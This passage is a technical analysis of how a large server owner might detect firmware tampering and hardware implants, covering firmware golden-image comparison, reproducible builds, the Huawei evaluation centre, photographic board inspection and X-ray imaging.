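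The code volumes are nested, like archives inside archives. Hughes (2024) reports in *Looking for LogoFAIL on your local system* that they use custom compression and section types that vary by vendor, and that working out how to unpack them took several programmer-months. An inspector can often avoid unpacking them, because if a compressed volume in the dump is identical to the one in the vendor's file, so are its contents. If the two differ, the inspector unpacks both and looks for changed, removed or added modules.

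The Management Engine's region mixes code with data that the engine writes while the machine runs. The code should match the golden image, but the data will not, and the engine may encrypt some of the data with a key that exists only in this chipset. The analysts can check little more than whether the data has a plausible size and structure.

An attacker can do damage without touching any code by changing the variable store, which holds the boot order, passwords and the keys that decide whose operating system the firmware will accept. An attacker who adds their own key could make the server accept a malicious boot program as genuine. The analysts therefore need a list of permitted values, which the owner has to write, as well as a golden image. Hughes also warns volunteers who upload their firmware for testing that it may contain an encrypted administrator password and keys they have set.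 An owner who collects thousands of dumps should therefore guard them carefully.

Unused space is worth checking closely, because a copy of genuine code in an area that should be empty would be strong evidence of a trick like the one that defeated Supermicro's signature check.

### When the vendor's own file is confusing

The Platform Security Processor in AMD's servers is a small processor that starts before the main one. Its firmware sits in the same flash as the main processor's but has no separate region, and lists called directories give the position of each piece. 3mdeb's *Diffing Firmware Images* notes that little official documentation of such details is public. 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) describes several consequences of this that the company ran into while porting coreboot to a Gigabyte board for AMD's Turin processors.

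Gigabyte's file contained two 16 MB images, the first for Genoa and the second for its successor, Turin. The analysis tool displayed only the first, so anyone who used its output as a reference for a Turin server would have compared the dump with the Genoa image.

A second tool reported a failed signature check and an inconsistent hash for the bootloader in Gigabyte's own release, most likely because the tool did not fully support the new format. A warning about a dump therefore means little until the analysts have run the same tool on the vendor's file. If the tool gives the same warning for both, the warning is probably harmless.

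AMD's public files were a worse problem. The directories in Gigabyte's image had 160 entries, against 107 in the coreboot image that 3mdeb built from AMD's published files. Those files also had a different root key, and the processor would not start with them. 3mdeb first suspected that Gigabyte had made its own key, but a package that AMD gives only to its partners contained the same key as Gigabyte's image, and the processor started with that package. AMD had apparently published files for pre-production processors. An inspector who used them as a golden image would have raised a false alarm on every clean server of this model.

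### Google's fleet comparison in 2016

Google tried this kind of comparison on its own computers a decade ago. In *Firmware Biopsy*, Google engineer tweek asked how a company could verify that its whole fleet runs the vendors' original firmware. Google's team combined Chipsec, Intel's program for inspecting firmware, with GRR, Google's tool for investigating many computers remotely. This let an investigator request a copy of the flash from machines across the fleet.

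Some collections failed because Chipsec did not support the hardware, the computer was a virtual machine, or the disk had no room for the image. The copies were also self-report, since they came through software on the suspect machine. The slides suggest reading the same firmware in two or more ways, so that an attacker has to falsify every reading consistently.

The slides list four things to compare an image with: earlier images from the same machine, the official version, images from other machines with the same version, and the same firmware read by another method. The last comparison checks whether the firmware was read correctly, and the other three check its contents.

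Comparing whole images by hash produced "lots of noise" because every image contained areas that vary. The team therefore sent the images to a separate server, which split them into parts and compared each part with the official version. People wrote rules by hand for each vendor and version to specify which differences the server should ignore. Such rules are hard to avoid, but each one creates a place where an attacker's change would go unnoticed. A rule that accepts a specific value, such as a valid network address, is better than one that skips the whole area.

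The slides report two unexpected findings, neither of which was an implant. Some machines had layout tables that gave full access to regions the main processor should not have been able to read. On others, the software copied the Management Engine's region even though the layout table forbade it. Similar machines with the same firmware version behaved normally. The slides trace this kind of behaviour to a chipset pin that overrides the flash protection. Some manufacturers connect the pin to a jumper, and others connect it to another controller on the board. The team wrote four lines of Python to check the setting remotely.

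An external programmer would have revealed the first problem but not the second, because the pin's state is not stored in the flash and a programmer bypasses the chipset's access rules. This is a good reason to collect images through software as well. A difference between the two images of the same chip would be especially valuable evidence.

Later tools automated more of the analysis. Facebook's open-source framework *AttestationFailureAnalysisService* investigates machines that have failed attestation. It takes the machine's firmware image and version number, downloads the original file for that version, and aligns the parts of the two files for comparison. Facebook archived the project in 2023 and continued it under another name. The same method would work on dumps from an external programmer, provided the owner has the old releases. Vendors sometimes remove these from their websites,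 so it is worth archiving every version on the day it is installed. Large reference collections are feasible, since Binarly (2026) has collected 80,000 images of UEFI firmware, the modern kind of host boot firmware, spanning more than ten years.

### A perfect match with a bad release

In December 2023 Binarly published LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo while a computer starts. According to a report quoted by LWN (2023), there were roughly a dozen critical flaws, and firmware from all three major independent BIOS vendors was affected. An attacker who replaced the logo with a specially made image could run code at one of the most sensitive stages of start-up.

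A server with this firmware could match its golden image exactly and have a valid signature, because the vulnerable code was the vendor's own. Linux Pro Magazine's *Hundreds of Consumer and Enterprise Devices Vulnerable to LogoFAIL* adds that an attacker could store the malicious logo image in an unsigned part of a firmware update or in a disk partition. A region-by-region comparison would find it in the firmware, unless the analysts had a rule to ignore logos. If it were on the disk, every byte of the flash could match the golden image while the server ran the attacker's code at each start. So the analysts also have to check whether the matching release has known flaws, and whether anything outside the flash can exploit them.

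It is hard to find out whether a release contains a particular fix. Hughes, who works on fwupd, a program that updates firmware on Linux, wanted to check whether manufacturers had fixed LogoFAIL. Vendors generally did not embed a software bill of materials, a list of components and their versions, in the firmware, so he could not simply look up the answer. His alternative was to copy the firmware through software, unpack it, find the module that loads the logo, and search it for byte patterns that distinguish the broken version from the repaired one. On Linux, this worked only with Intel's chips at the time because AMD did not want software to read the flash, although a $2 programmer could read the same data.

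A component list would have saved Hughes much of this work, but it is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote it. *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird* (Lebon, 2026) points out that the builder of a software container can supply a harmless list and still put malware in the image. Hughes's patterns are less convenient, but they test the code itself.

A malicious release is harder to detect than a vulnerable one. A valid signature proves only that someone with the vendor's private key signed the image. If a thief uses a stolen key to sign an altered image for one target, comparing the dump with the public release still reveals the change. But if an insider adds a backdoor to the public release, every customer's golden image contains the backdoor and every dump matches. Comparing hashes with other customers doesn't help, because they all have the same file.

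An independent review offers some protection. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. in which outside security companies examine vendors' firmware. NCC Group's *OCP S.A.F.E. How to* explains that the reviewer reports its findings, the vendor fixes them, and the reviewer tests again. To claim the programme's endorsement, the vendor must publish a short report on that combination of product and firmware. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announced compliance for the company's OpenBMC-based firmware.

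A reviewed firmware version is a better choice for the golden image, provided the owner confirms that the vendor's file is the one the reviewers examined. But the vendor decides whether to publish a review's findings, so a missing report may mean that the result was bad or that no review took place. Reviewers looking for ordinary flaws may also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### Rebuilding firmware from source

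Reviewing source code is of little use if the vendor ships something else. A reproducible build lets an owner check for this, because anyone who compiles the same source in the specified way gets the same file, bit for bit. If the owner's build matches the vendor's release, nobody has added anything to the release that isn't in the source, unless the same compromised tool produced both files.

Small differences between builds can prevent a match. 3mdeb (2019) found that older coreboot images included the names of the computer and user that built them. The company built its firmware in containers that received a random name each time, so every image was different. A network boot component caused further differences. None of these differences affected how the firmware worked, but until 3mdeb removed them, a mismatch was not evidence of tampering.

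Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* describes a continuing test that builds each coreboot image twice under slightly different conditions and compares the results. The test leaves out payloads (the programs that coreboot starts once the hardware is ready). It is a good way to find accidental differences, but it would not find a corrupted compiler, because both builds use the same one.

Prospects are better for BMCs than for host firmware. OpenBMC uses Yocto, a set of tools for building customised Linux systems, and regularly imports updates to the Yocto ecosystem's layers of build instructions (OpenBMC, 2025). In *Yocto*, the developer rossburton (2024) writes that Yocto's core gives identical results by default, even on different kinds of computer and for different users. A manufacturer's finished BMC image may not, because it adds the manufacturer's own code.

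Intel's release notes list the exact revisions of OpenBMC and of Intel's additions that an outsider would need to rebuild the image. But the image also contains compiled firmware for dozens of power supplies and several other parts, which an owner can't rebuild without the source. Nor can the owner reproduce Intel's signature without Intel's private key. The practical solution is to set the signature aside, compare everything the owner can build from source, and list the rest as unverified.

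For host firmware, the remaining part is larger. Even 3mdeb's open-source firmware for the Gigabyte board needs AMD's signed and encrypted files before the processor will start. A complete match would still not establish the quality of the code. Reproducible Builds' *A tale of several distros joining forces* (2025) points out that insecure software remains insecure even if its build is reproducible.

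### What it took to match Huawei's software

The longest public attempt to link a vendor's shipped software to its source code took place in Britain. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010 to examine Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the British authorities oversaw its work. Its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, could read Huawei's source code, but first they needed to know that the software running on British networks was built from it.

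The centre aimed for what it called binary equivalence, which meant building a product from source and getting a result equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to Huawei's release. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the source code. Huawei appears not to have provided all of it until 2017.

By 2018 one product, which connects broadband customers to the network, had a repeatable build, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software their networks lacked. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why progress was slow. The virtual machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input. Components with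 apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the source code the centre had examined was the code in use.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 annual report, the centre had now verified eight product builds, eight years after the first attempt. But each was still a special project for Britain, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, doubted Huawei would continue the work. Four British operators were also using five different versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to repeat much of its analysis. The 2021 report records another eight builds that met expectations, and Huawei's commitment to provide equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

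The 2019 report also warns that a match between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". That year the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects it identified to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

Huawei's case is probably harder than most. Its products were old and complicated, and a modern BMC with public source code and a tidy build process should take far less time. But the British authorities had advantages that a server buyer lacks, including access to the vendor's private source code, a dedicated laboratory and the power to influence Huawei's sales. A company that buys 12,500 servers may persuade a manufacturer to supply complete images, old releases and build instructions, and it should ask for them before signing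 the contract. For firmware that it cannot rebuild, it must rely on the vendor's release, checked against servers bought through another channel. That reference works well for detecting changes made to the servers after the vendor published the firmware, but it does not protect against a malicious vendor.

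## Photographing boards and counting components

A manufacturer can check a circuit board against its design files or its bill of materials. The design files are the computer model from which the factory makes the board. According to *The Big Hack Explained*, a University of Florida review by Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), such a model gives the location of every component and the layout of every layer, including the traces (the copper lines that connect components) and the vias (the plated holes that join one layer to another). The bill of materials is simpler and is enough for counting parts, but checking a board against it won't reveal a rerouted trace.

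The third reference is a physical golden board. It shows what a camera will see, including details the documents may leave out, such as the colour of the capacitors and the logos on the chips. One way to get a trustworthy one is to buy a few boards through another channel, photograph both sides, and have a laboratory take them apart. If the laboratory finds nothing wrong, the photographs can serve as the reference even though the boards have been destroyed.

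As with firmware, none of these references protects against a malicious manufacturer, which would include the implant in all of them.

Photographing every board on the day it arrives is also worthwhile. A technician who opens the same server two years later can then compare the board with its own earlier picture, which avoids most of the normal variation between boards. However, the photographs can't show that a board was clean on delivery.

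### Inventories that the server reports itself

Some manufacturers offer an electronic inventory, which is easy to confuse with a component-count audit. The manufacturer lists a machine's main components, usually with their serial numbers, in a digitally signed document called a platform certificate. When the server arrives, the buyer runs a program on it that lists its components and compares the list with the certificate. If someone swapped a memory module or a network card in transit, the serial numbers should not match. NIST, the American standards agency, demonstrates the procedure in its practice guide SP 1800-34.

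The signature protects the manufacturer's list, but the program compiles its own list from identifying data that the components return. A substitute could return the original's serial number. Most parts on the board, such as resistors and capacitors, have no electronic identity, and an attacker would be unlikely to design an in-line implant that identifies itself.

A platform certificate is still useful in a physical inspection. A technician can compare the serial numbers it lists with those printed on the parts, without relying on the server's own software.

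### FitzPatrick's counts and his order of work

Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, was one of the two named sources in Bloomberg's Supermicro story and later expressed doubts about it. In Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, he estimates that a server motherboard has at least tens of components with firmware, hundreds of active logic components (chips that process signals) and thousands of passive components, such as resistors and capacitors.

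Other counts are roughly the same size. *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) describes an assessment in which d'Antoine's team found about 76 presumed-active components on each motherboard and about 12 more on the network card. One image in *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022), a collection of labelled board photographs, shows roughly 1,500 components and 4,000 pieces of printed text.

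FitzPatrick's inspection starts with a complete inventory, which the inspector compares with the most detailed documentation the vendor will provide. The inspector then looks for unexpected modules and repair wires and asks the vendor whether they belong there. If the vendor can't account for one, the inspector analyzes it exhaustively before anything else.

The inspector next examines any extra parts. He or she identifies each one by its markings, measures its inputs and outputs while the board is running, removes it, and reads any firmware it contains. A laboratory then opens the package and compares the chip inside with a known good one. The fourth step is to X-ray the whole board and repeat these checks on any component that looks wrong.

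The inspector then repeats the analysis for every other component. FitzPatrick would start with those on slow serial connections, such as the one between a flash chip and the BMC, then move on to unmarked parts, then to larger and active components. He would leave passive components for last, perhaps checking them in batches, but says a thorough assessment must include them.

This order is sensible because the early steps are the cheapest, leave the board intact and would find the crudest implants. The later steps destroy the board, so an owner cannot use them on servers that must return to service, and FitzPatrick himself thinks most owners should spend the money on something else. In the example cluster, only the inventory and the search for extra parts and wires are practical for every board. Cameras and software can speed up both.

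### From a photograph to a list of parts

In automated optical inspection, software checks photographs of a board for anything that differs from what should be there. Factories have used it for decades to find manufacturing faults, and it can also reveal an added part.

The technician first disconnects the power and uncovers as much of the board as possible. Jessurun and colleagues recommend removing stickers and disconnecting smaller boards that plug into the main one, since an attacker could easily hide a component underneath. Heat sinks are harder to remove. After taking one off a server processor, the technician must clean the surfaces and apply fresh thermal paste, and each removal risks damage. If the heat sinks stay on, the inspection record should list the areas they covered.

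The next step is to photograph both sides of the board under even light. Jessurun and colleagues used a Nikon D850 with a two-second delay, so that pressing the shutter wouldn't shake the camera, and photographed a colour chart whenever they changed the camera's position or zoom. A polarising filter reduces reflections from shiny parts.

Resolution limits what one photograph can show. The D850 produces images of 8,256 by 5,504 pixels. If a large server motherboard of 330 by 305 mm fills the frame, each millimetre spans about 18 pixels, so a capacitor of 1.0 by 0.5 mm covers about 18 by 9 pixels. That should be enough to see that the capacitor is present, but not to examine it closely. The technician can take several close-ups and stitch them together with software, but this can introduce distortion and misalignment at the seams.

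The software then aligns the photograph with the reference. It finds landmarks that are in the same place on every board, such as mounting holes, and shifts, rotates and scales the image until they match those in the reference. An alignment error of half a millimetre would move a small capacitor by its own width, so the software might report one part missing and another added.

To detect components, the software can compare each small area with the same area in a picture of a golden board. Without such a picture, it has to recognise components by their appearance, which is hard even for people. Jessurun and colleagues show a temperature sensor, two inductors, a ferrite bead (which suppresses electrical noise) and a capacitor that look so similar that an untrained person could easily confuse them.

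Next, the software reads the markings on the chips and the labels printed on the board. A label such as R201 is a reference designator. It identifies one position in the bill of materials, and the R usually means resistor. On crowded boards, designers put labels wherever there is room, sometimes far from the part or so close together that they form one long string. Many small capacitors have no markings, so a photograph can confirm their size, colour and position but not their electrical value.

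Finally, the software compares its list with the bill of materials and reports parts that are extra, missing or different. A person has to decide what each difference means.

### How well the software performs

Mehta and colleagues call the whole procedure AutoBoM, short for automatic bill of materials, and give two early examples, both using images from a digital microscope. In the first, a conventional program deleted every green pixel, which removed the board and left the components. It then smoothed their outlines and sorted them by colour and shape. In the second, the team trained a neural network on images in which people had marked the components. The network found only capacitors because it had too few labelled examples of other components.

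The review describes the results as promising in controlled conditions but reports a significant drop in performance, without giving a figure, in real inspections, where the board's colour and material, the lighting and the density of components all vary. For example, a program that deletes green pixels works only on a green board, and it would also delete a green component. The review also presents Bloomberg's disputed Supermicro story as fact, although its account of the imaging methods doesn't depend on that story.

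The FPIC collection came from the same university and was meant to ease the shortage of training images. The paper's text lists 261 images of 93 boards, but one of its tables lists 271 images of 97 boards. The collection has over 71,000 labelled items, which is large for this field but small for machine learning. The photographs show ordinary boards, so they can't be used to measure how often software would find an implant.

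Newer tests show how hard it is for software to inspect an unfamiliar board. In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) tested software using 615 images of 197 board designs, in which people had marked 9,435 places where a component was missing. No design appeared in both the training and test images. Their best method failed to find 75% of the missing components, and the standard detectors failed to find at least 87%. Every method also missed at least 51% of the components that were present.

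General AI models did poorly too. In *UniPCB*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate components and defects in board images, and scored the answers from 0 to 100, penalising both missed items and false detections. The best general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.6, while a much smaller model that the team had trained on circuit boards scored 51.1. The general models date from 2025, and their successors may do considerably better.

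Both tests concern quality control, under harsher conditions than those in a cluster. An owner of 12,500 servers has thousands of copies of a few designs and can photograph them all in the same frame under the same lamps. One family of methods, which learns what a normal board looks like and flags deviations, failed completely. Villa and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of an aligned reference for each design, which the owner can supply.

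There is some evidence that direct comparison can detect deliberate tampering. Jessurun and colleagues cite work in which De Oliveira's team found modifications to fuel-pump controller boards by comparing them with reference boards. A server motherboard is far more crowded, so this result is only weak evidence of how sensitive the method would be for a server owner.

### The manufacturer has the design files and the buyer usually does not

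Mehta and colleagues distinguish between a manufacturer, which can check a board against its own files, and an end user, who has only the board. The user can still photograph it and generate a list of parts, but must then ask an expert or the manufacturer whether the list is right.

Supermicro says that its employees inspect boards at its contractors' factories, using automated optical inspection among other methods, and that it repeatedly tests each board against its design. Such checks could reveal a change made by a dishonest contractor. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson explains that factories scan the bare layers and compare them with the design files before fitting any components, so an attacker who needed an extra hole or trace would also have to defeat that scan. But factory checks offer no protection against interdiction, and the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's account of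 them.

Supermicro's letter to customers after Bloomberg's story also says that no one else in the manufacturing process has full information about a motherboard's design. This secrecy may hinder a dishonest contractor, but it also denies buyers the best reference for checking their boards. Design documents can still leak, and AppleInsider reports that attackers stole schematics of Apple's servers from the manufacturer Foxconn in May 2026. An attacker can therefore have better documents than an owner who is looking for an implant.

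Without a trusted reference, inspectors must rely on judgement. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that reading images of chips without one is subjective and error-prone, and the same applies to boards. Cybord sells software that, according to EMSNow's *Cybord Launches ShieldScan for PCBA inspection and electronics security*, inspects assembled boards for implants and unauthorised replacements without a bill of materials or design files. The announcement gives no test results. The software may well recognise a counterfeit chip by its markings, but it is hard to see how it could detect that a genuine, ordinary-looking part doesn't belong on a particular board.

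A buyer can also make its own reference record of a board's components, and Apple may once have done so. In March 2016 The Information reported that Apple had assigned people to photograph motherboards and annotate each chip with its function and why it was there. Fortune (2016) repeated the story, and Apple declined to comment. The Information also reported that Apple had long suspected someone of intercepting its servers and adding chips and firmware. Gruber (2016) quotes a passage that attributes that suspicion to one unnamed person. After Bloomberg's story, Apple (2018) denied that it had found malicious chips in its servers. The evidence that Apple photographed its boards is thin, and none of these reports shows that the photographs revealed an implant.

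The reported method, asking why each chip is there, is good even if the story is wrong. It requires only datasheets and a patient engineer, and the answers apply to every board of the same design. At ten minutes per chip, checking the 76 presumed-active parts in d'Antoine's assessment would take about 13 hours. The thousand or more passive parts are harder to check because an outsider often can't tell why a designer chose a particular capacitor.

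A better option for a large buyer is to make the bill of materials a condition of the purchase. FitzPatrick notes that volume customers have the leverage to get detailed documents from a vendor. The buyer should also ask for the list of approved substitute parts and a record of every design change and repair, because most differences an inspector finds will have an innocent explanation.

### Odd parts on a Supermicro board

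The American company River Loop Security took apart Supermicro motherboards to test the claims in Bloomberg's story. Working without a schematic, the team removed the cases and internal shields, collected whatever chip documentation they could find, and followed the traces with high-resolution scans and electrical probes (River Loop Security, 2018). Where necessary, they reconstructed the list of connections by hand. They were looking for links between normally unrelated parts of the board, such as an external serial connection and the storage controller.

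Hudson reports some findings from d'Antoine, who worked on the teardown. In several places the printed label did not match the component beside it. At least one component sat on a test pad, a bare contact meant for measuring instruments. An X-ray showed that this part was an inductor, a coil, although a component in that position looks very much like an implant. River Loop found no suspicious chips that warranted opening.

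Mismatched labels are not unusual. Jessurun and colleagues found boards with a resistor in a position marked L, the usual letter for an inductor, and another board with the same label twice. They note that it's hard to tell whether the design, the printing or the component is wrong.

| What the inspector sees | A common innocent reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An empty footprint (a set of pads with no component) | One board design serves several models, or the maker left out an option | The bill of materials for that exact model |
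| A chip with another maker's logo | The usual part was scarce or expensive | The list of approved substitutes |
| A part of a different size, or on neighbouring pads | The board accepts more than one package | The substitutes list and a data sheet |
| A loose wire or hand-soldered part | The factory corrected a fault in the board | The repair record for that serial number |
| Several changes in one area | A newer revision of the board | The revision number and a matching reference |
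| A label that doesn't fit the component | A printing or design error | The design files, or a measurement of the part |

River Loop explains the first two rows from experience. Vendors leave footprints empty so that they can switch parts when prices or supplies change, or so that one board can serve several products. The company adds that servers have many parts and that the number sometimes varies between devices. The total count is therefore a poor test, and it would also miss an added chip if a capacitor were missing. The audit has to compare the board with the list position by position.

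An empty footprint usually means that the maker left a part out, but a part where the reference shows bare pads means that someone added it. An unused footprint near the BMC is a plausible place to add one. Hudson notes that Bloomberg's illustration, an artist's impression, placed the alleged chip on such a footprint.

FitzPatrick suspects fraud after engineering and business reasons. Counterfeit and salvaged parts are common enough that one company, Hudson reports, expected cheap substitutes on every production run it did not supervise. A fake chip is a good reason to reject a board, but its supplier most likely wanted to save money.

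An attacker could use any innocent explanation for an unfamiliar part as a cover story. An inspector who dismisses every unfamiliar logo as a substitute part will eventually miss an implant. It is safer to require a document for the specific part and position. If the vendor cannot produce one, the part needs an X-ray.

Some buyers have tried the much simpler check of weighing devices. River Loop repeats an anonymous commenter's story that their employer, a credit card company, weighed every incoming device, and even that was not enough. A chip the size of a grain of rice weighs a tiny fraction of a gram, so normal differences in solder and components could easily hide it.

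### 1,250 false alarms

Even very accurate software would raise many false alarms across the example cluster. Suppose an audit checks 1,000 parts, the low end of FitzPatrick's estimate, on one motherboard in each of the 12,500 servers. That makes 12.5 million comparisons, not counting GPU boards, network cards and power supplies. If the software wrongly reports a difference once in every 10,000 comparisons, the inspectors have 1,250 false alarms to investigate.

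If the errors are independent, they affect about 1,190 boards, or nearly one in ten. One person would need almost eight working weeks to check the alarms at 15 minutes each. An error rate of 1% would produce 125,000 alarms, an average of ten per board.

Real implants would be hard to pick out among the false alarms. If someone had intercepted 20 of the servers and the audit flagged half of the implants, 10 of the 1,260 alarms would be genuine. An inspector would have to clear more than a hundred harmless differences for each implant found, and after weeks of that might well stop looking carefully.

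Photographing each board twice, with the lamps moved between pictures, would greatly reduce false alarms. If the software reports only differences that appear in both pictures, and its errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1,250 to about 0.13. The errors would not be fully independent, because a misleading shadow or a misread label may appear in both pictures. The software would also miss more implants under this rule. An implant that it has an 80% chance of detecting in one picture has only a 64% chance of being detected in both.

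A second photograph does not help with real differences that have innocent causes, since a substitute capacitor looks the same in every picture. In a large cluster, though, inspectors can group these differences. If the same unfamiliar capacitor is in the same position on 3,000 boards, they can ask the vendor about it once instead of investigating 3,000 alarms. They should still ask, because implants seeded across many boards would produce the same kind of group. If an unfamiliar part appears on only a few boards, those boards deserve the closest look.

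Neither grouping nor better lighting helps if an attacker has replaced a chip with one that looks identical from outside. The photographs match, so the software flags nothing, and the inspector needs a way to see inside the package.

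## X-ray inspection and the problem of substituted chips

X-rays pass easily through the plastic around a chip and the board beneath it, so an X-ray image can show parts that no camera can see. As Asadi explains in *X-ray Tomography* (2019), this works because an object lets some of the rays through and its different materials absorb different shares of them. The intensity that remains falls exponentially with thickness:

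I = I₀ · e^(−μx)

I₀ and I are the beam's intensity before and after it passes through the material, x is the material's thickness, and μ is a coefficient that depends on the material and the energy of the rays. At 60 kiloelectronvolts (keV), μ is about 14.3 per centimetre for copper and 0.75 for silicon, according to standard tables. A copper layer 0.3 mm thick therefore stops about 35% of the rays. A silicon die, the small slab that holds a chip's circuits, stops only about 2% at the same thickness. As a result, solder, traces and wires show clearly in the image, but the circuits on the die are almost invisible.

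Ordinary X-ray tubes emit a mixture of energies. Dense parts absorb the lower-energy rays first, which distorts the image around them. Mehta and colleagues also warn of false features where dense and light materials meet, and a server board has thousands of such places. A sharp image needs a small X-ray source, which has to run at low power, so finer images generally take longer. Asadi's examples range from 25 watts for a source 50 µm wide to 2 watts for one 0.9 µm wide.

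### Single images, slices and volumes

The quickest method is a single projection, with the source on one side of the board and the detector on the other. It flattens the board into one image, so a chip on top, a capacitor underneath and anything between the layers overlap.

Computed tomography (CT) separates overlapping features by combining many X-ray projections, taken while the object turns through 180 or 360 degrees, into a three-dimensional volume. It suits compact objects better than circuit boards, because when a board is edge-on to the beam, the rays must cross its whole width and few get through. Shimadzu's *An Example Observation of a Large Mounted Circuit Board Using Xslicer SMX-6000* notes that an operator has to cut a large board to scan it this way, which rules out CT for any server that must return to service.

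Laminography avoids the edge-on view. The source and detector circle at an angle to the board, so the rays cross only its thickness, as *A square cross-section FOV rotational CL (SC-CL) and its analytical reconstruction method* (2024) explains. Without side views, neighbouring slices blur into each other somewhat. For a large board, the machine has to scan one area at a time and stitch the results together, according to *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024).

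The amount of data depends mostly on resolution. At 25 µm per pixel, a flat image of a 330 by 305 mm server motherboard has 161 million pixels and takes up 0.3 GB at two bytes per pixel. If the board is 2 mm thick, a full volume at the same resolution has 80 slices and takes up 26 GB. At 10 µm, the volume takes up about 400 GB, which agrees with the hundreds of gigabytes per sample that Mehta and colleagues mention. Storing the 10 µm volumes for all 12,500 motherboards in the example cluster would take about 5 million GB.

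| | Single projection | Laminography | Computed tomography |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | All layers on top of each other | Separate layers, with some blurring | A full volume, viewable from any direction |
| Scan time | Seconds per image | Under a minute to several minutes per board on factory machines | Often hours |
| Resolution | Depends on magnification | Commonly 6 to 30 µm per pixel | Below 1 µm for very small samples |
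| Data for one motherboard | 0.3 GB at 25 µm | 26 GB at 25 µm, 400 GB at 10 µm | The same for an equal volume, but a whole board rarely fits |

### How fast factory machines have become

X-ray machines on assembly lines are far faster than the hours that Mehta and colleagues reported in 2020 for a volumetric image, though that figure may still be true of a laboratory scanner. Omron's *VT-X750 In-line Full Inspection System* (2026) gives about 20 seconds for a full three-dimensional inspection of both sides of a medium-sized board. The board stays flat while the source and detector circle it, so the geometry is close to laminography, although Omron calls the method CT.

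Much of the gain came from keeping the machine moving, whereas the previous model stopped for every picture. According to Shichiro in *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, continuous movement cut the time for one field of view from 7.7 to 3.2 seconds, and the time for one customer's car-electronics board from about 70 to 35 seconds.

Omron's 20-second figure accompanies a drawing of a 160 by 240 mm board. Scaling by area gives about 52 seconds for a server motherboard, so one machine could scan 12,500 of them in about 180 hours. If the 52 seconds is for a scan at 25 µm per pixel, a scan at 10 µm would take five or six minutes, because each field of view covers less of the board. These estimates are based on a manufacturer's best case and leave out loading. Removing the boards from their servers would take much longer than scanning them.

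Inspection speed also depends on what the machine checks for. Omron's software mainly checks solder joints for gaps, bridges and misplaced parts. It can also report foreign objects, but a neatly soldered implant may look like any other component. To find one, an owner would need software that compares each scan with a scan of a golden board. Omron can generate inspection programs from the design files, but most buyers do not have those files.

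Krastev's *Developments of the X-ray Inspection Technology for PCBAs* describes how manufacturers combine in-line machines with slower, higher-resolution standalone ones, which they often use to verify what the in-line machines found. The same arrangement would suit a server owner, who could scan many boards quickly and send the few suspicious ones to a laboratory.

### What the X-ray adds to a photograph

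An X-ray can reveal parts between the board's layers. It can also reveal a chip disguised as a resistor, because a real resistor has no die and no fine wires connecting a die to its package. Huang, whose work on infrared inspection is discussed below, notes that an X-ray shows the size of a die and the position of its wires. X-ray inspection is a good way to check the thousand or more passive parts on a server board, since a photograph shows only their outsides.

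X-rays can also show the traces and vias inside the board, so an inspector with the design files can look for altered connections. Interpretation still takes skill. River Loop's suspicious part on a test pad turned out to be a coil. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson mentions people who found odd hardware inside Ethernet sockets and assumed it was an implant. He thinks most of these parts were the small transformers often built into such sockets.

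An X-ray does not show a chip's function or firmware. Two flash chips with different contents look the same, and two chips with different circuits may also look the same. Hudson gives the example of counterfeit FTDI serial chips, which had the same markings as the real ones but a completely different design inside, as someone discovered by opening them. An X-ray might expose a fake whose die is the wrong size, but an attacker who knows that the buyer uses X-rays can choose a die of similar size and copy the wiring.

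Seeing the circuits themselves requires much finer imaging. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory scanner that can image chip features 160 nm wide, whereas commercial tools typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm. With an earlier detector, the scanner took about 240 hours to record the same small region.

A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, can do better. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a 12.5-hour scan of a piece of a modern chip measuring 25 by 93 µm. At that rate, one square millimetre would take more than seven months. The paper is about reducing that time, but a synchrotron fills a building, and nobody will use one to inspect a cluster.

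### Heat sinks, cold plates and copper

The size of an AI server's boards is no longer much of an obstacle to X-ray inspection. Omron's larger VT-X750 accepts boards of up to 1,200 by 610 mm. PCB Directory's *TRI launches new high throughput 3D AXI inspection system* describes a TRI machine that accepts boards of up to 1,000 by 660 mm and has a resolution of 7 to 25 µm. ViTrox's *V810Ai S2 XLW* can handle a board 1.3 metres square that weighs 25 kg.

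Metal is harder to image through. In a board with 24 continuous copper layers, each 35 µm thick, the copper lets through about 30% of the rays at 60 keV, which is enough for an image. A cold plate, the metal block that carries coolant over a processor, may add another 5 mm of copper, which alone lets through less than 0.1% at that energy. Raising the energy to 100 keV lets about 13% through the cold plate's copper, but a thin silicon die then stops only about 1.3% of the rays instead of 2.2%, making the die even harder to see.

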